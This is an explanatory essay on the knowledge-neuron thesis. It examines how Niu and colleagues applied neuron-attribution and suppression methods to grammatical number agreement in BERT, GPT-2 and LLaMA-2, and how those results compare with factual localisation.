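# What editable grammar shows about the knowledge-neuron thesis

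## What is the knowledge-neuron thesis, and why test it on grammar?

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, or to a blanked-out token. After training on large amounts of text, it completes many factual sentences correctly. For example, a GPT model reliably continues "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". According to the knowledge-neuron thesis, the model stores facts in its MLP layers and retrieves them from there, and changing the MLP weights can change the facts.

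Much of the support for the thesis comes from experiments in which researchers altered a small part of a model and changed its answer. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same methods to grammatical agreement, the requirement that two words match in a feature such as number (*those horses*, not *that horses*). They found that agreement was localised in much the same way as facts, and concluded that MLP layers do not hold knowledge at all. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the thesis claims, and its claims grew over several papers.

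### MLP layers as key-value memories

Most language models are transformers, stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP layer (also known as a feed-forward layer), which works on each position separately. An MLP layer consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinearity between them, and its intermediate units are the neurons of the thesis. These layers make up about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, yet their function was obscure when Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read them. Leaving out bias terms, the layer computes

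$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here *x* is a vector that represents the text so far, *f* is the nonlinearity, and *K* and *V* are the two matrices. Row *i* of *K* is a key, row *i* of *V* is a value, and neuron *i* links them. The better *x* matches the key, the more active the neuron is, and the more of the value goes into the layer's output.

One key, for example, responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a". The matching value, converted into probabilities over the vocabulary, puts most of its weight on "while". So when the text ends in something like "they waited for a", the neuron becomes active and pushes the prediction towards "while". This pair stores a regularity of English phrasing rather than a fact about the world.

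To test this reading, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each key, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word, while those in the upper layers were more often topics, such as television shows.

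The values fitted the picture less well. Geva and colleagues checked how often a value's top token was the token that followed the key's strongest trigger. In the ten lowest layers this almost never happened. In higher layers the rate rose to 3.5%, far above chance (0.0004%) but still only about one neuron in thirty. A typical input also activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top token is not the top token of any single neuron. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was a common word like "the" or "of" 60% of the time. The MLP layer is thus a memory in a rather loose sense, because it blends hundreds of entries at each step, and Geva and colleagues described those entries as patterns.

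### From patterns to facts

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) moved from patterns to facts in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, which coined the term "knowledge neuron". They wrote each fact as a triple of two entities and a relation, such as Ireland, Dublin and *capital*. They studied BERT, a model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. BERT has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all. For each fact, they used a gradient-based search to find the neurons that contributed most to the probability of the correct word, and kept those that scored highly across many wordings of the fact.

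The wordings came from PARAREL, a dataset that expresses facts as fill-in-the-blank prompts, with several templates for each relation. Dai and colleagues kept 34 relations with an average of 8.63 templates each, for a total of 253,448 prompts covering 27,738 facts. The search returned an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. For the fact linking Ireland and Dublin, it returned two, neuron 2141 in layer 9 and neuron 1122 in layer 10.

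Niu and colleagues summarise this as the claim that a fact sits in 2 to 5 neurons. The range needs some care, because Dai and colleagues adjusted a threshold until the average number of neurons fell between two and five. The small number is therefore partly a setting of the search, and the evidence has to come from what the neurons do. Here the results were real but moderate:

- Suppression, which means setting a neuron's activation to zero while the model runs, lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average. Doubling the activations raised it by 31.17%.
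- The same suppression on a comparison set, chosen simply for high activation, lowered the probability by 1.47%.
- Rewriting the neurons' values, by subtracting the old answer's word vector and adding a multiple of the new one's, made the new answer the top prediction in 34.4% of cases. With random neurons it never did.

Nor did the search keep returning the same all-purpose neurons. Two facts with different relations shared only 0.09 neurons on average.

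In the founding study, Dai and colleagues expected their search to pick up some "false-positive" neurons that express "syntactic or lexical information". To filter these out, they kept only neurons that recurred across different wordings. Niu and colleagues used the same search to look for the grammatical information that the founding study had treated as noise.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) proposed a different location for factual knowledge. Working mainly on GPT-2 XL, which reads only from left to right, they damaged the model's representation of a sentence's subject, then restored single internal states to see which ones recovered the right answer. Middle MLP layers mattered most at the last token of the subject, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. From this they proposed that middle MLP layers recall properties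 of the subject and attention in later layers copies the result to the position where the model makes its prediction.

They also replaced the single neuron as the unit of storage with the whole second matrix of an MLP layer, which they treated as one associative memory. They explicitly distinguished this view from the per-neuron view of Geva and colleagues, and they conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact. Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one such matrix so that the model gives a new answer about a chosen subject.

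Niu and colleagues use the name "knowledge-neuron thesis" for two different accounts of how MLP weights store facts. Dai and colleagues found a handful of neurons, mostly in the topmost layers of BERT, while Meng and colleagues found a distributed memory in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. They may disagree about the layers partly because Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank, whereas Meng and colleagues examined every position in the prompt.

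Researchers still use that vocabulary. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search to models that handle images as well as text. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives "a knowledge retrieval module" as one interpretation of the MLP layer.

### Localisation, editability and storage

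Discussions of the thesis often treat three separate claims as one. Localisation is the claim that a few neurons, or one layer, matter far more than the rest for a given output. Editability is the claim that changing those parts changes the output in the intended way. Storage is the claim that the fact is stored in those parts. Researchers can measure localisation and editability directly, but they have to infer storage.

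To confirm that factual associations "are indeed stored in the MLP modules" their tracing had identified, Meng and colleagues used ROME to edit facts at various layers and token positions. Edits worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which matched the tracing results. They took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

But a search can find neurons that give little control over the model's answer. When Meng and colleagues tried Dai and colleagues' neuron-editing method on GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 28.7% of cases, only slightly above the 22.2% in the unedited model. With ROME, the figure was 100%. Tracing also doesn't always identify the best place to edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which tries ROME on a non-transformer architecture, cites work by Hase and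 colleagues for this point.

The most important step here is the inference that a fact is stored wherever an edit can change it. Editing part of a model might change its answer because the fact was stored there, or because that part only affects the choice between candidate words, whatever their source. Successful edits to facts are consistent with both explanations. A more telling test would apply the same methods to something that the model does reliably and that is not a fact about the world. Meng and colleagues left room for such a test, noting that they had not investigated other kinds of learned belief, "such as logical, spatial, or numerical knowledge".

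### Minimal pairs and BLiMP

Agreement is a good candidate. English demonstratives agree in number with their nouns (*that chair*, *those chairs*), present-tense verbs agree with their subjects, and reflexive pronouns agree with the words they refer back to. Linguists study such rules with minimal pairs, each made up of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ in only one feature, as in "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs".

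*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) is an English benchmark of these pairs, with 67 grammatical paradigms of 1,000 pairs each, in 12 groups. Eight paradigms test agreement between determiner and noun, and six test agreement between subject and verb. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. A program generated the sentences from templates written by linguists. Human judges then rated a sample, and their majority verdict matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time. On determiner–noun agreement, GPT-2 scored 93.3%, slightly above the 92.2% of individual human judges, so it clearly has a behaviour that a search for neurons could explain.

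Some template sentences are odd ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), though Warstadt and colleagues point out that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so the comparison stays fair. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) adds that template sentences often have low structural diversity. This could matter more than oddity in a neuron search, because Dai and colleagues' filter relies on prompts "diverse enough" for irrelevant neurons to drop out, and a thousand sentences built on one template may share much besides agreement.

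Niu and colleagues recast a minimal pair so that it has the same shape as a fact. Where a fact is a source, a target and a relation (*s*, *t*, *r*), an item of grammar is a source, a target and a syntactic phenomenon (*s*, *t*, *p*):

| | Fact | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The capital of Canada is ___ | Carl cures ___ horses |
| Source (*s*) | Canada | horses |
| Target (*t*) | Ottawa | those |
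| Third element | relation: *capital* | phenomenon: determiner–noun agreement |
| False target (*t*\*) | Rome, Vienna, any other city | that |

In their general definition, Niu and colleagues treat the determiner as the source and the noun as the target. The table follows their main experiment, which reverses these roles. The reversal works for BERT, which uses the words on both sides of the blank, but not for GPT-2, where the target has to come last. For models like GPT-2, they leave out the paradigms that do not fit.

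The bottom row of the table shows why Niu and colleagues used grammar. They call the possible false capitals of Canada "seemingly endless", and they use different ones themselves, changing Ottawa to Rome in the paper and setting it against Vienna in their online summary. The choice matters because some false answers are easier to install than others. After earlier work found that standard tests often used false answers the model already scored as likely, which made editing look easier than it was, Meng and colleagues built their own test set from false answers the model had scored as unlikely. A minimal pair avoids this choice because it supplies exactly one wrong answer, the same for every model and method. Thousands of these pairs already exist.

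However, facts and grammar are less alike than the notation suggests. A model has to learn each country's capital separately, because no general principle implies that Canada's capital is Ottawa. But *horses* takes *those* because of a rule that covers every plural noun in English, including nouns that a model has rarely or never seen after *those*. A neuron for grammatical number would therefore be more like a neuron for a whole category than a neuron for one fact.

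### Formal and functional competence

The comparison also bears on an older question about what language models learn. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities, which is needed to choose *are* over *is* in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep". Functional competence is the ability to use language in real-world situations, and it includes factual knowledge about the world, reasoning and social understanding.

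In people, formal and functional linguistic abilities can fail separately. Patients with severe aphasia may lose nearly all their language and still play chess or draw on their knowledge of the world, while patients with semantic dementia can go on speaking but struggle with facts such as the typical color of a pumpkin, which is orange. Brain imaging also supports the separation, since the regions that respond to sentences do not respond to arithmetic or logic. Mahowald and colleagues speculate that a model that used language as people do would also need, or at least benefit from, separate mechanisms for the two. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) looks for such a separation inside current models.

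Niu and colleagues class agreement as formal and facts as functional, and they suggest that if one editing method works equally well on both, a single mechanism may serve both. They argue that success with the methods that were supposed to reveal stored facts is no sign of stored knowledge, because those methods work in much the same way on the choice between *that* and *those*. On their account, MLP layers hold "token expression patterns", regularities in which tokens follow which contexts, and these fall short of knowledge of either grammar or the world. Warstadt and colleagues, by contrast, speak freely of a model's "linguistic knowledge".

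## How were neurons for grammatical number found?

Niu and colleagues looked for agreement inside BERT with the search method that Dai and colleagues had built for facts. The main experiment uses a BLiMP paradigm whose paired sentences differ only in the determiner, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses".

### Scoring a neuron on one prompt

The prompt is "Carl cures ___ horses" and the target is *those*. Take one neuron, and let $\overline{w}$ be its activation at the blank when BERT reads the prompt normally. Let $P(a)$ be the probability that BERT gives to *those* when one holds this activation at a value $a$ and leaves the rest of the model alone. The neuron's attribution score is then

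$$\mathrm{Attr} = \overline{w}\int_0^1 P'(\gamma\,\overline{w})\,d\gamma$$

where $P'$ is the gradient of the probability with respect to the activation. In words, one turns the neuron up from zero to its normal level, measures at each point how steeply the probability of *those* is changing, and adds up the results. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 evenly spaced steps. A positive score means that the neuron makes *those* more likely, and a negative score that it makes *those* less likely.

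The score uses integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) that adds up gradients as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value. A single gradient at the normal activation would be simpler but can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 without the input. Integrated gradients avoids this error because the sum includes the gradients from where the function was still rising.

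The score uses only the probability of the correct word and leaves out *that*, the ungrammatical word in the minimal pair. A neuron that makes both *those* and *that* more likely can therefore score as highly as one that favours *those* over *that*. Niu and colleagues contrast singular and plural only afterwards, when they compare the neurons found for different determiners.

### From scores to a short list

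Each prompt produces a score for each of BERT's 36,864 neurons. The search keeps the neurons that score at least 20% of the highest score on that prompt. Because the cut-off is relative, nearly any prompt will yield at least one neuron, even one where no single neuron matters much.

The next step compares prompts. For facts, Dai and colleagues had about nine wordings per relation, so a neuron had to pass the cut-off on roughly seven of them. An agreement item has no such alternative wordings, so Niu and colleagues used sentence frames instead. The 1,000 sentence pairs in the paradigm contain 283 distinct combinations of a determiner and a noun, since some nouns occur more than once. They put each combination, such as *those horses*, into all 1,000 sentences in place of the original determiner and noun, which makes 283,000 prompts. Some of these are nonsensical, as "Carl cures those chairs"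 would be.

For each combination, the search starts by keeping the neurons that pass the 20% cut-off in at least 70% of the frames. If fewer than two neurons qualify, the 70% threshold drops by five percentage points at a time. If more than five qualify, it rises in the same steps. The search stops when between two and five neurons remain. The method therefore again sets the number of neurons, but it does not determine which ones remain or whether the same ones return for different nouns.

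Changing the frame filters out neurons that respond to *Carl* or *cures*, but not those that respond to what stays constant across the frames, including the noun, the target word and the fact that a determiner belongs in the blank. The search for facts has the same gap. An independent open-source replication of Dai and colleagues' work, *knowledge neurons*, lists negative examples (prompts that express a different fact in the same way) as future work. Niu and colleagues already have such examples, because they put singular and plural nouns through the same 1,000 frames. A neuron that responds to the blank in general should turn up for both.

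### Attribution and suppression

Niu and colleagues, like Dai and colleagues before them, support the search by suppressing the neurons it found and measuring how the model's probabilities change. This looks like a separate test, but for a single neuron the integral has an exact value. Substituting $a = \gamma\overline{w}$ gives

$$\overline{w}\int_0^1 P'(\gamma\,\overline{w})\,d\gamma \;=\; \int_0^{\overline{w}} P'(a)\,da \;=\; P(\overline{w}) - P(0)$$

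The score equals the probability of *those* with the neuron intact minus its probability with the neuron set to zero. If the probability is 0.60 with the neuron intact and 0.45 with it at zero, the score is 0.15, regardless of how the probability changes in between. Sundararajan and colleagues note that this is a special case of a property of integrated gradients they call completeness. Completeness means that the scores of all the variables that change add up to the total change in output. When only one variable changes, its score is the whole change.

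Suppression sets the neuron to zero. The code in a tutorial on Niu's website, *Knowledge Neuron Suppression*, zeroes neuron 1094 in layer 9 at the position of the blank, where the search also scores neurons. So, going by the formula, the search ranks neurons by how much suppressing them would lower the probability of the correct word. If suppressing the top neurons on the same prompts then makes that word less likely, the result mostly repeats the search's measurement, apart from the small error of its 20-step approximation.

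This applies to facts as much as to grammar. Dai and colleagues describe no separate set of prompts for their suppression test, and the worked example in *knowledge neurons* uses seven sentences about Paris to find neurons, then measures suppression on the first of those sentences. The 29.03% drop for knowledge neurons, against 1.47% for highly active neurons, is therefore less impressive than it looks, because Dai and colleagues chose only the knowledge neurons for the drop they cause.

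Some of the evidence goes beyond the formula, though. The relative cut-off doesn't determine the size of the drop, so that size is informative. Dai and colleagues also suppressed several neurons at once, and their joint effect need not equal the sum of their separate effects. Doubling an activation takes it outside the range between zero and its normal value, so the formula doesn't guarantee the 31.17% rise they found. The formula also covers only the target word, which matters for agreement because Niu and colleagues also measured the effect on words such as *several* and *every*.

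Dai and colleagues did run one check on new sentences. They collected 210,217 texts from the Bing search engine that contained both entities of a fact, hid the answer, and recorded the average activation of that fact's neurons. It was 0.485, compared with 0.019 for texts that contained only the first entity and −0.018 for random text. The comparison is imperfect because they hid the answer in the first group but a random word in the comparison texts, so a neuron that only promotes an answer word such as *Dublin* might produce a similar gap.

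Their individual examples are harder to explain that way. The neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 6.36 on a sentence that described Dublin as "the capital and largest city of Ireland", but −0.30 on one that mentioned a "Dublin experience" in "Ireland's famed city". The hidden word was *Dublin* both times. The activation of these neurons seems to depend on the context as well as the hidden word, though the word *capital* alone could activate them.

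### One neuron at a time or a whole layer

A neuron's score equals the effect of suppressing it if the calculation changes that neuron and keeps the others at their normal level, as in the formula in both papers. The formula doesn't show whether the two teams' code does this, and there is good reason to doubt that it does.

The reason is that changing neurons one by one, with 20 steps for each, takes 737,280 gradient calculations per prompt. Suppressing each neuron in turn would be far quicker, since it takes 36,864 ordinary runs of the model, and it would give the same answer exactly. Gradients save time only when one calculation serves many neurons, which is possible if all the neurons in a layer increase from zero together. BERT's 12 layers would then need 240 calculations per prompt.

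Dai and colleagues report that the search took 13.3 seconds on average for a fact with nine prompts. Scaling one neuron at a time would take about 6.6 million gradient calculations, or half a million per second, which is implausibly fast for BERT on the graphics processors they used. Scaling one layer at a time would take 2,160, or about 160 per second. The grammar search, with 283,000 prompts, would need about 209 billion calculations by neuron or about 68 million by layer. The running time strongly suggests that Dai and colleagues scaled whole layers, and the size of the grammar search makes it likely that Niu and colleagues did too, but neither paper states this.

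Attribution methods of this kind already existed. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) describes one that moves the model's input from a baseline to its actual value, so that all the activations in a layer change together. It then credits each neuron with the part of the change in output that the neuron's own gradients account for.

If all 3,072 neurons in a layer are scaled up from zero together, their scores add up to the probability with the layer intact minus the probability with the layer at zero. But the score of one neuron can differ from the effect of suppressing it, as an example that Sundararajan and colleagues give for another purpose shows. Suppose the output is the smaller of two values, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. As both rise from zero in proportion, $x_1$ is always the smaller, so it receives a score of 1 and $x_2$ receives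 0. Yet setting either value to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Conversely, a value can get a positive score even though suppressing it alone changes nothing. Suppose the output is $x_1 + x_2$, capped at 1, and both values are 1. Each gets a score of 0.5 when they rise together, but either one is enough to keep the output at 1. Redundant neurons in a language model could behave like this.

So if the code scales whole layers, a neuron with a high score could fail the suppression test. The test is still fairly weak, because the two measures agree whenever the probability responds roughly linearly to the activations, and because it uses the same prompts and target word as the search.

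The single-neuron formula is still used. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) gives it with the log probability of an answer in place of the probability. By the same derivation, the score is the log of the ratio of the answer's probability with the neuron to its probability without it.

### The singular and plural neurons

Niu and colleagues first averaged the attribution scores over all prompts for each of the four determiners. One neuron, 2096 in layer 10, had a high average for both *this* and *that*. Another, 1094 in layer 9, had a high average for both *these* and *those*. They then counted how often each neuron survived the full search for the separate combinations of determiner and noun. The paper gives these shares twice, in the main text and in a longer appendix table, and the figures differ somewhat:

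| Neuron | Where reported | *this* | *that* | *these* | *those* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2096 in layer 10 | main text | 93% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 2096 in layer 10 | appendix | 88% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| 1094 in layer 9 | both | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1835 in layer 11 | appendix | 92% | 90% | 3% | 0% |
| 2686 in layer 11 | main text | 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| 2686 in layer 11 | appendix | 0% | 85% | 0% | 4% |
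| 2339 in layer 9 | main text | 33% | 0% | 32% | 0% |

The disagreement over neuron 2096 makes little practical difference, because in both versions the neuron appears for most singular combinations and no plural ones. Neuron 1094 has a much cleaner pattern, appearing for every plural combination and no singular one. Niu and colleagues interpret both as neurons for grammatical number. They suspect that plurals are easier for BERT to recognise because its tokeniser, which splits many words into pieces, often separates the plural ending from the rest of the noun.

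The plural result is striking because nothing in the search refers to number. The search handled each combination separately, so it could have returned different neurons for *those horses* and *those chairs*. It also found the same two neurons in the three related BLiMP paradigms where the determiner is the target. One uses irregular nouns such as *oases*, another puts an adjective before the noun, and the third does both.

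Some other neurons in the table fit a different pattern. Neuron 2686 in layer 11 appears almost only for the word *that*. Neuron 2339 in layer 9 appears for about a third of the combinations with *this* and with *these*, and never for *that* or *those*. *This* and *these* differ in number, but both refer to things near the speaker, so the neuron may be related to distance. However, a third of the combinations is weak evidence, and Niu and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

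These cases show how much the search depends on the target word. With the determiner blanked out, *these horses* and *those horses* produce the same prompt, so BERT's activations are identical for both. The only difference is which word's probability goes into the formula. When neuron 2339 appears for *these* and not for *those*, this can only be because it affects the probabilities of the two words differently.

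The other BLiMP results for BERT support the same conclusion. When the target is the verb, as in the choice between *hasn't* and *haven't* in "Jeffrey hasn't criticized Donald", the neurons for singular and plural are different ones. Neither 2096 nor 1094 is among them or on the lists for reflexive pronouns such as *themselves*. When the target is the noun, the lists for determiner–noun agreement contain 20 or more neurons. Two of the plural neurons, 1178 in layer 10 and 2995 in layer 11, are also the only plural neurons listed for subject–verb agreement with the noun as the target. BERT has to predict a plural noun in both cases, whether it is matching the noun to a determiner or a verb.

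So "number neurons" is a slightly too broad name for 2096 and 1094. They respond to the number of a determiner that BERT is about to predict, and the search gives no evidence that they serve number agreement in general. This fits Niu and colleagues' view that MLP layers hold regularities about which tokens to expect. The result is also partly due to the method, which scores neurons only at the blank and only by their effect on one word. It would miss a neuron that registered the plural at the position of *horses* if an attention layer then carried that information to the blank.

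### Selection by hand

The search found more than 30 neurons across the 283 combinations, but most appeared in only a few per cent of any determiner's combinations. Niu and colleagues chose the two number neurons from this list themselves, and choosing the singular one required judgement.

Neuron 1835 in layer 11 was the best candidate on frequency alone. According to the appendix, it appeared for 92% of the combinations with *this* and 90% of those with *that*, more than neuron 2096. But it also appeared for 3% of the combinations with *these*, where it was very strong. Niu and colleagues report that neuron 1835 did not localise grammatical number well, either alone or with neuron 2096, and they dropped it.

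Leaving out neuron 1835 is sensible if the aim is to find a neuron that matches the grammatical category, but less so if the aim is to find out whether such a neuron exists. Niu and colleagues chose neuron 2096 partly for its zeros under *these* and *those*, so those zeros can't also count as a discovery about the singular neuron. With neuron 1835 included, the result would be that BERT's main neurons for singular determiners mostly, but not always, follow the distinction between singular and plural. That result would arguably have fit their thesis better, because they go on to argue that the patterns in MLP neurons resemble linguistic categories without quite matching them. They didn't have to make a similar choice for the plural neuron.

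Niu and colleagues also used suppression to select neurons. For the other grammatical phenomena and models, they first listed the neurons that commonly appeared for a grammatical property, then tested by hand whether suppressing them significantly changed the model's behaviour. They describe this as similar to the procedure for their main paradigm. If they kept neurons because suppressing them had an effect, finding such an effect later cannot confirm that they chose the right ones. This problem arises whether the code scales one neuron or a whole layer, unlike the identity between score and suppression.

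Dai and colleagues applied a fixed rule to their 27,738 facts, so their search was less open to this kind of choice. A stricter test for grammar would have been to choose the neurons using half of the nouns and half of the frames, fix the list, and measure suppression on the other half. The plural neuron would very probably pass, since it appeared for every plural noun in the set. The singular neuron's result is harder to predict, because someone using half of the data might well have picked neuron 1835 instead.

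## Is agreement as concentrated in a few neurons as facts are?

The search is set to return about two to five neurons for either grammar or facts, so finding two for the number of a determiner and two to five for a fact doesn't show that both are equally concentrated. Niu and colleagues therefore compared grammar and facts on three other measures and concluded that both are localised to a similar degree. Their figures support this for BERT but not for GPT-2.

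### Three measures of localisation

The first measure is the number of neurons that pass the 20% cut-off on at least 70% of the prompts, the share at which the search starts. The second is the final threshold, the share of prompts at which two to five neurons remain and the search stops. When few neurons recur across prompts, the search has to lower this threshold, so a low value is a sign of weak localisation.

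Both numbers depend on the 20% cut-off, so Niu and colleagues added a third measure that has no cut-off. A prompt's attribution pattern is the full list of its neurons' scores. One scales each of *n* patterns to length 1, puts them side by side as the columns of a matrix, and finds the matrix's largest singular value, $\sigma_1$. The similarity score is then

$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

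Here $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest possible sum of the patterns' squared projections onto a single line, so it measures how well one line can fit them all. If all the patterns are parallel, $\sigma_1^2$ is $n$ and $R^2$ is 1. If they are all at right angles to each other, $\sigma_1^2$ is 1 and $R^2$ is 0.

For two prompts, the score $R^2$ is the absolute value of *c*, the cosine of the angle between their patterns. When *c* is positive, the best line runs halfway between the two patterns, and each pattern's squared projection onto it is $(1+c)/2$, so $\sigma_1^2 = 1 + c$ and $R^2 = c$. When *c* is negative, the same reasoning works with one pattern reversed and gives $R^2 = |c|$. With more prompts, the score behaves much like an average cosine, and if every pair of patterns has the same positive cosine, $R^2$ equals it exactly.

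$R^2$ therefore measures whether different prompts produce the same pattern, not whether a few neurons dominate it. It would be 1 if ten thousand neurons contributed equally on every prompt, and 0 if each prompt relied on a single neuron but always a different one. The neuron count is also ambiguous, because a count near zero means that no neuron matters consistently and a count of 30 means that many do, and neither matches the claim that a fact is stored in a few neurons.

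### Grammar against facts in three models

Niu and colleagues report these measures for 34 factual relations from PARAREL and for determiner–noun agreement. The agreement figures cover eight BLiMP paradigms in BERT and four each in GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

| Model | Measure | Determiner–noun agreement | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | neurons at starting threshold | 1.86–9.79 | 0.17–28.99 |
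| BERT | final threshold | 0.62–0.78 | 0.52–0.96 |
| BERT | $R^2$ | 0.55–0.67 | 0.21–0.87 |
| GPT-2 | neurons at starting threshold | 0.06–1.32 | 1.54–42.13 |
| GPT-2 | final threshold | 0.45–0.62 | 0.65–0.95 |
| GPT-2 | $R^2$ | 0.15–0.24 | 0.27–0.76 |
| LLaMA-2 | neurons at starting threshold | 3.38–4.93 | 0.04–18.1 |
| LLaMA-2 | final threshold | 0.44–0.48 | 0.36–0.80 |
| LLaMA-2 | $R^2$ | 0.24–0.48 | 0.16–0.80 |

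Only the ranges are safe to use for facts, because the published figures for BERT and GPT-2 seem to be mismatched with the names of their relations. The GPT-2 neuron counts are listed as 1.968, 10.090, 10.433 and later 19.898, 2.603, 21.989, which is how a computer orders numbers when it sorts them as text.

In BERT, the figures for grammar fall within the ranges for facts on all three measures. On $R^2$, all eight paradigms score higher than the median factual relation (about 0.52). The prompts may explain part of this. The frames for *those horses* share one BLiMP template, so they differ less from each other than the wordings of a fact do. That alone should make the attribution patterns for grammar vary less.

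In GPT-2, the highest-scoring grammar paradigm falls below the lowest-scoring factual relation on all three measures. The gaps between these extremes are small, but the typical factual relation is far above the grammar paradigms, with a median of about 10 neurons at the starting threshold and an $R^2$ of about 0.56. In the simplest grammar paradigm, an average of 0.06 neurons passed at that threshold, so no neuron passed for at least 94% of the combinations.

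Niu and colleagues are therefore right to call their BERT figures "comparable", but the word would be wrong for GPT-2. This matters because their conclusion covers "recent transformer-based language models" in general, and their argument depends on grammar and facts looking alike. A defender of the knowledge-neuron thesis could argue that in GPT-2 the search picks out facts better than grammar, as it should if it finds stored facts.

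That reply would be stronger if the GPT-2 comparison were fairer. The only paradigms that suit GPT-2 are those where the model predicts the noun, as in "Carl cures those ___". Many nouns could come next, whereas "The capital of Canada is ___" has one right answer. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because the choice is nearly as open when BERT predicts the noun, and its $R^2$ there is 0.56 to 0.67. Subject–verb agreement would be a better test for GPT-2, since the choice is between two forms of one verb. Niu and colleagues searched for subject–verb agreement neurons but published the three measures only for determiner–noun agreement.

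The difference between the two models does fit an earlier result. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) found in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* that neurons for subject–verb agreement are sparser in masked models such as BERT, which fill in blanks, than in autoregressive models such as GPT-2, which predict the next token.

The LLaMA-2 results are harder to interpret. The grammar figures lie within the factual ranges, but the final thresholds are near the bottom of their range, and only three of the 34 factual relations end as low as 0.48. The neuron counts and the thresholds also seem to conflict. An average of 3.38 neurons would normally leave the threshold near 0.70, yet it fell to 0.44. If the search followed its stated rule, many combinations must have had fewer than two neurons and some others a large number. Two of the four paradigms also have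 identical figures and lists of neurons, although their prompts differ, so they may not be separate results.

### Predicting the determiner and predicting the noun

BLiMP tests determiner–noun agreement in two directions. In "Carl cures those/that horses" the determiner varies, and in "Craig explored that grocery store/stores" the noun does. The rule is the same in both, but the search finds far fewer neurons when the determiner is the target: one in BERT for the singular and one for the plural. When the noun is the target, Niu and colleagues list about 20 to 35 neurons for each number, and neither of the two neurons from the determiner search is among them. They leave explaining this difference to future work.

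A likely reason is that the determiner is always one of four words, while the noun can be one of many. The attribution score measures only the effect on the target word, so a neuron that raises the probability of *horses* specifically, or of animal words in general, scores well when the target is *horses* but not when it is *chairs*. Each noun therefore adds a few neurons of its own to the combined list.

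Still, four neurons appear on the plural lists of all four paradigms with the noun as the target: 698 and 2158 in layer 9, 1178 in layer 10 and 2995 in layer 11. So the search seems to find a small set of neurons that favour plural nouns in general, along with others that favour particular words.

The lengths of these lists are limited evidence, though, because Niu and colleagues selected the neurons partly by hand. When the noun is the target in subject–verb agreement ("The woman/women cleans every public park"), they list only one singular and two plural neurons, even though the nouns vary there too. The counts at the starting threshold, which involve no hand selection, show a smaller asymmetry in the same direction. An average of 1.86 to 2.60 neurons pass when BERT predicts the determiner, and 3.94 to 9.79 when it predicts the noun.

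The other two measures give the opposite result. The final threshold is higher for nouns (0.71 to 0.78) than for determiners (0.62 to 0.69), and $R^2$ is slightly higher too. By these measures, the noun paradigms, with dozens of neurons, are better localised than the determiner paradigms, with two. This is because the measures capture how consistent the patterns are, not how few neurons they involve. That also weakens the comparison with facts, because a relation and a paradigm can have the same $R^2$ while one depends on three neurons and the other on thirty.

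### A rule or a set of output words

A rule of number agreement should apply whichever word the model has to predict. In BERT, the neurons involved mostly change with the class of word in the blank, which suggests that each neuron makes a particular set of output words more likely.

The best candidate for something more general comes from subject–verb agreement in LLaMA-2. Niu and colleagues list the same single neuron for singular verbs in all four paradigms where the verb is the target: neuron 566 in layer 31, the last layer. Two of these paradigms put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". A neuron that merely followed the nearest noun would favour *don't* here. But a neuron that raises the probability of singular verbs whenever the rest of the model has identified the subject as singular would also appear in all four paradigms. The search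 doesn't show whether neuron 566 helps to determine the subject's number or only helps to produce the matching verb.

GPT-2 is similarly stable, with the same five singular and ten plural neurons in all four paradigms. In BERT, the lists change when a distracting noun comes between the subject and the verb. Neurons 1073 and 1307 in layer 11 appear for plural verbs in simple sentences, but only neuron 2253 in layer 9 remains when the distracting noun is inside a relative clause.

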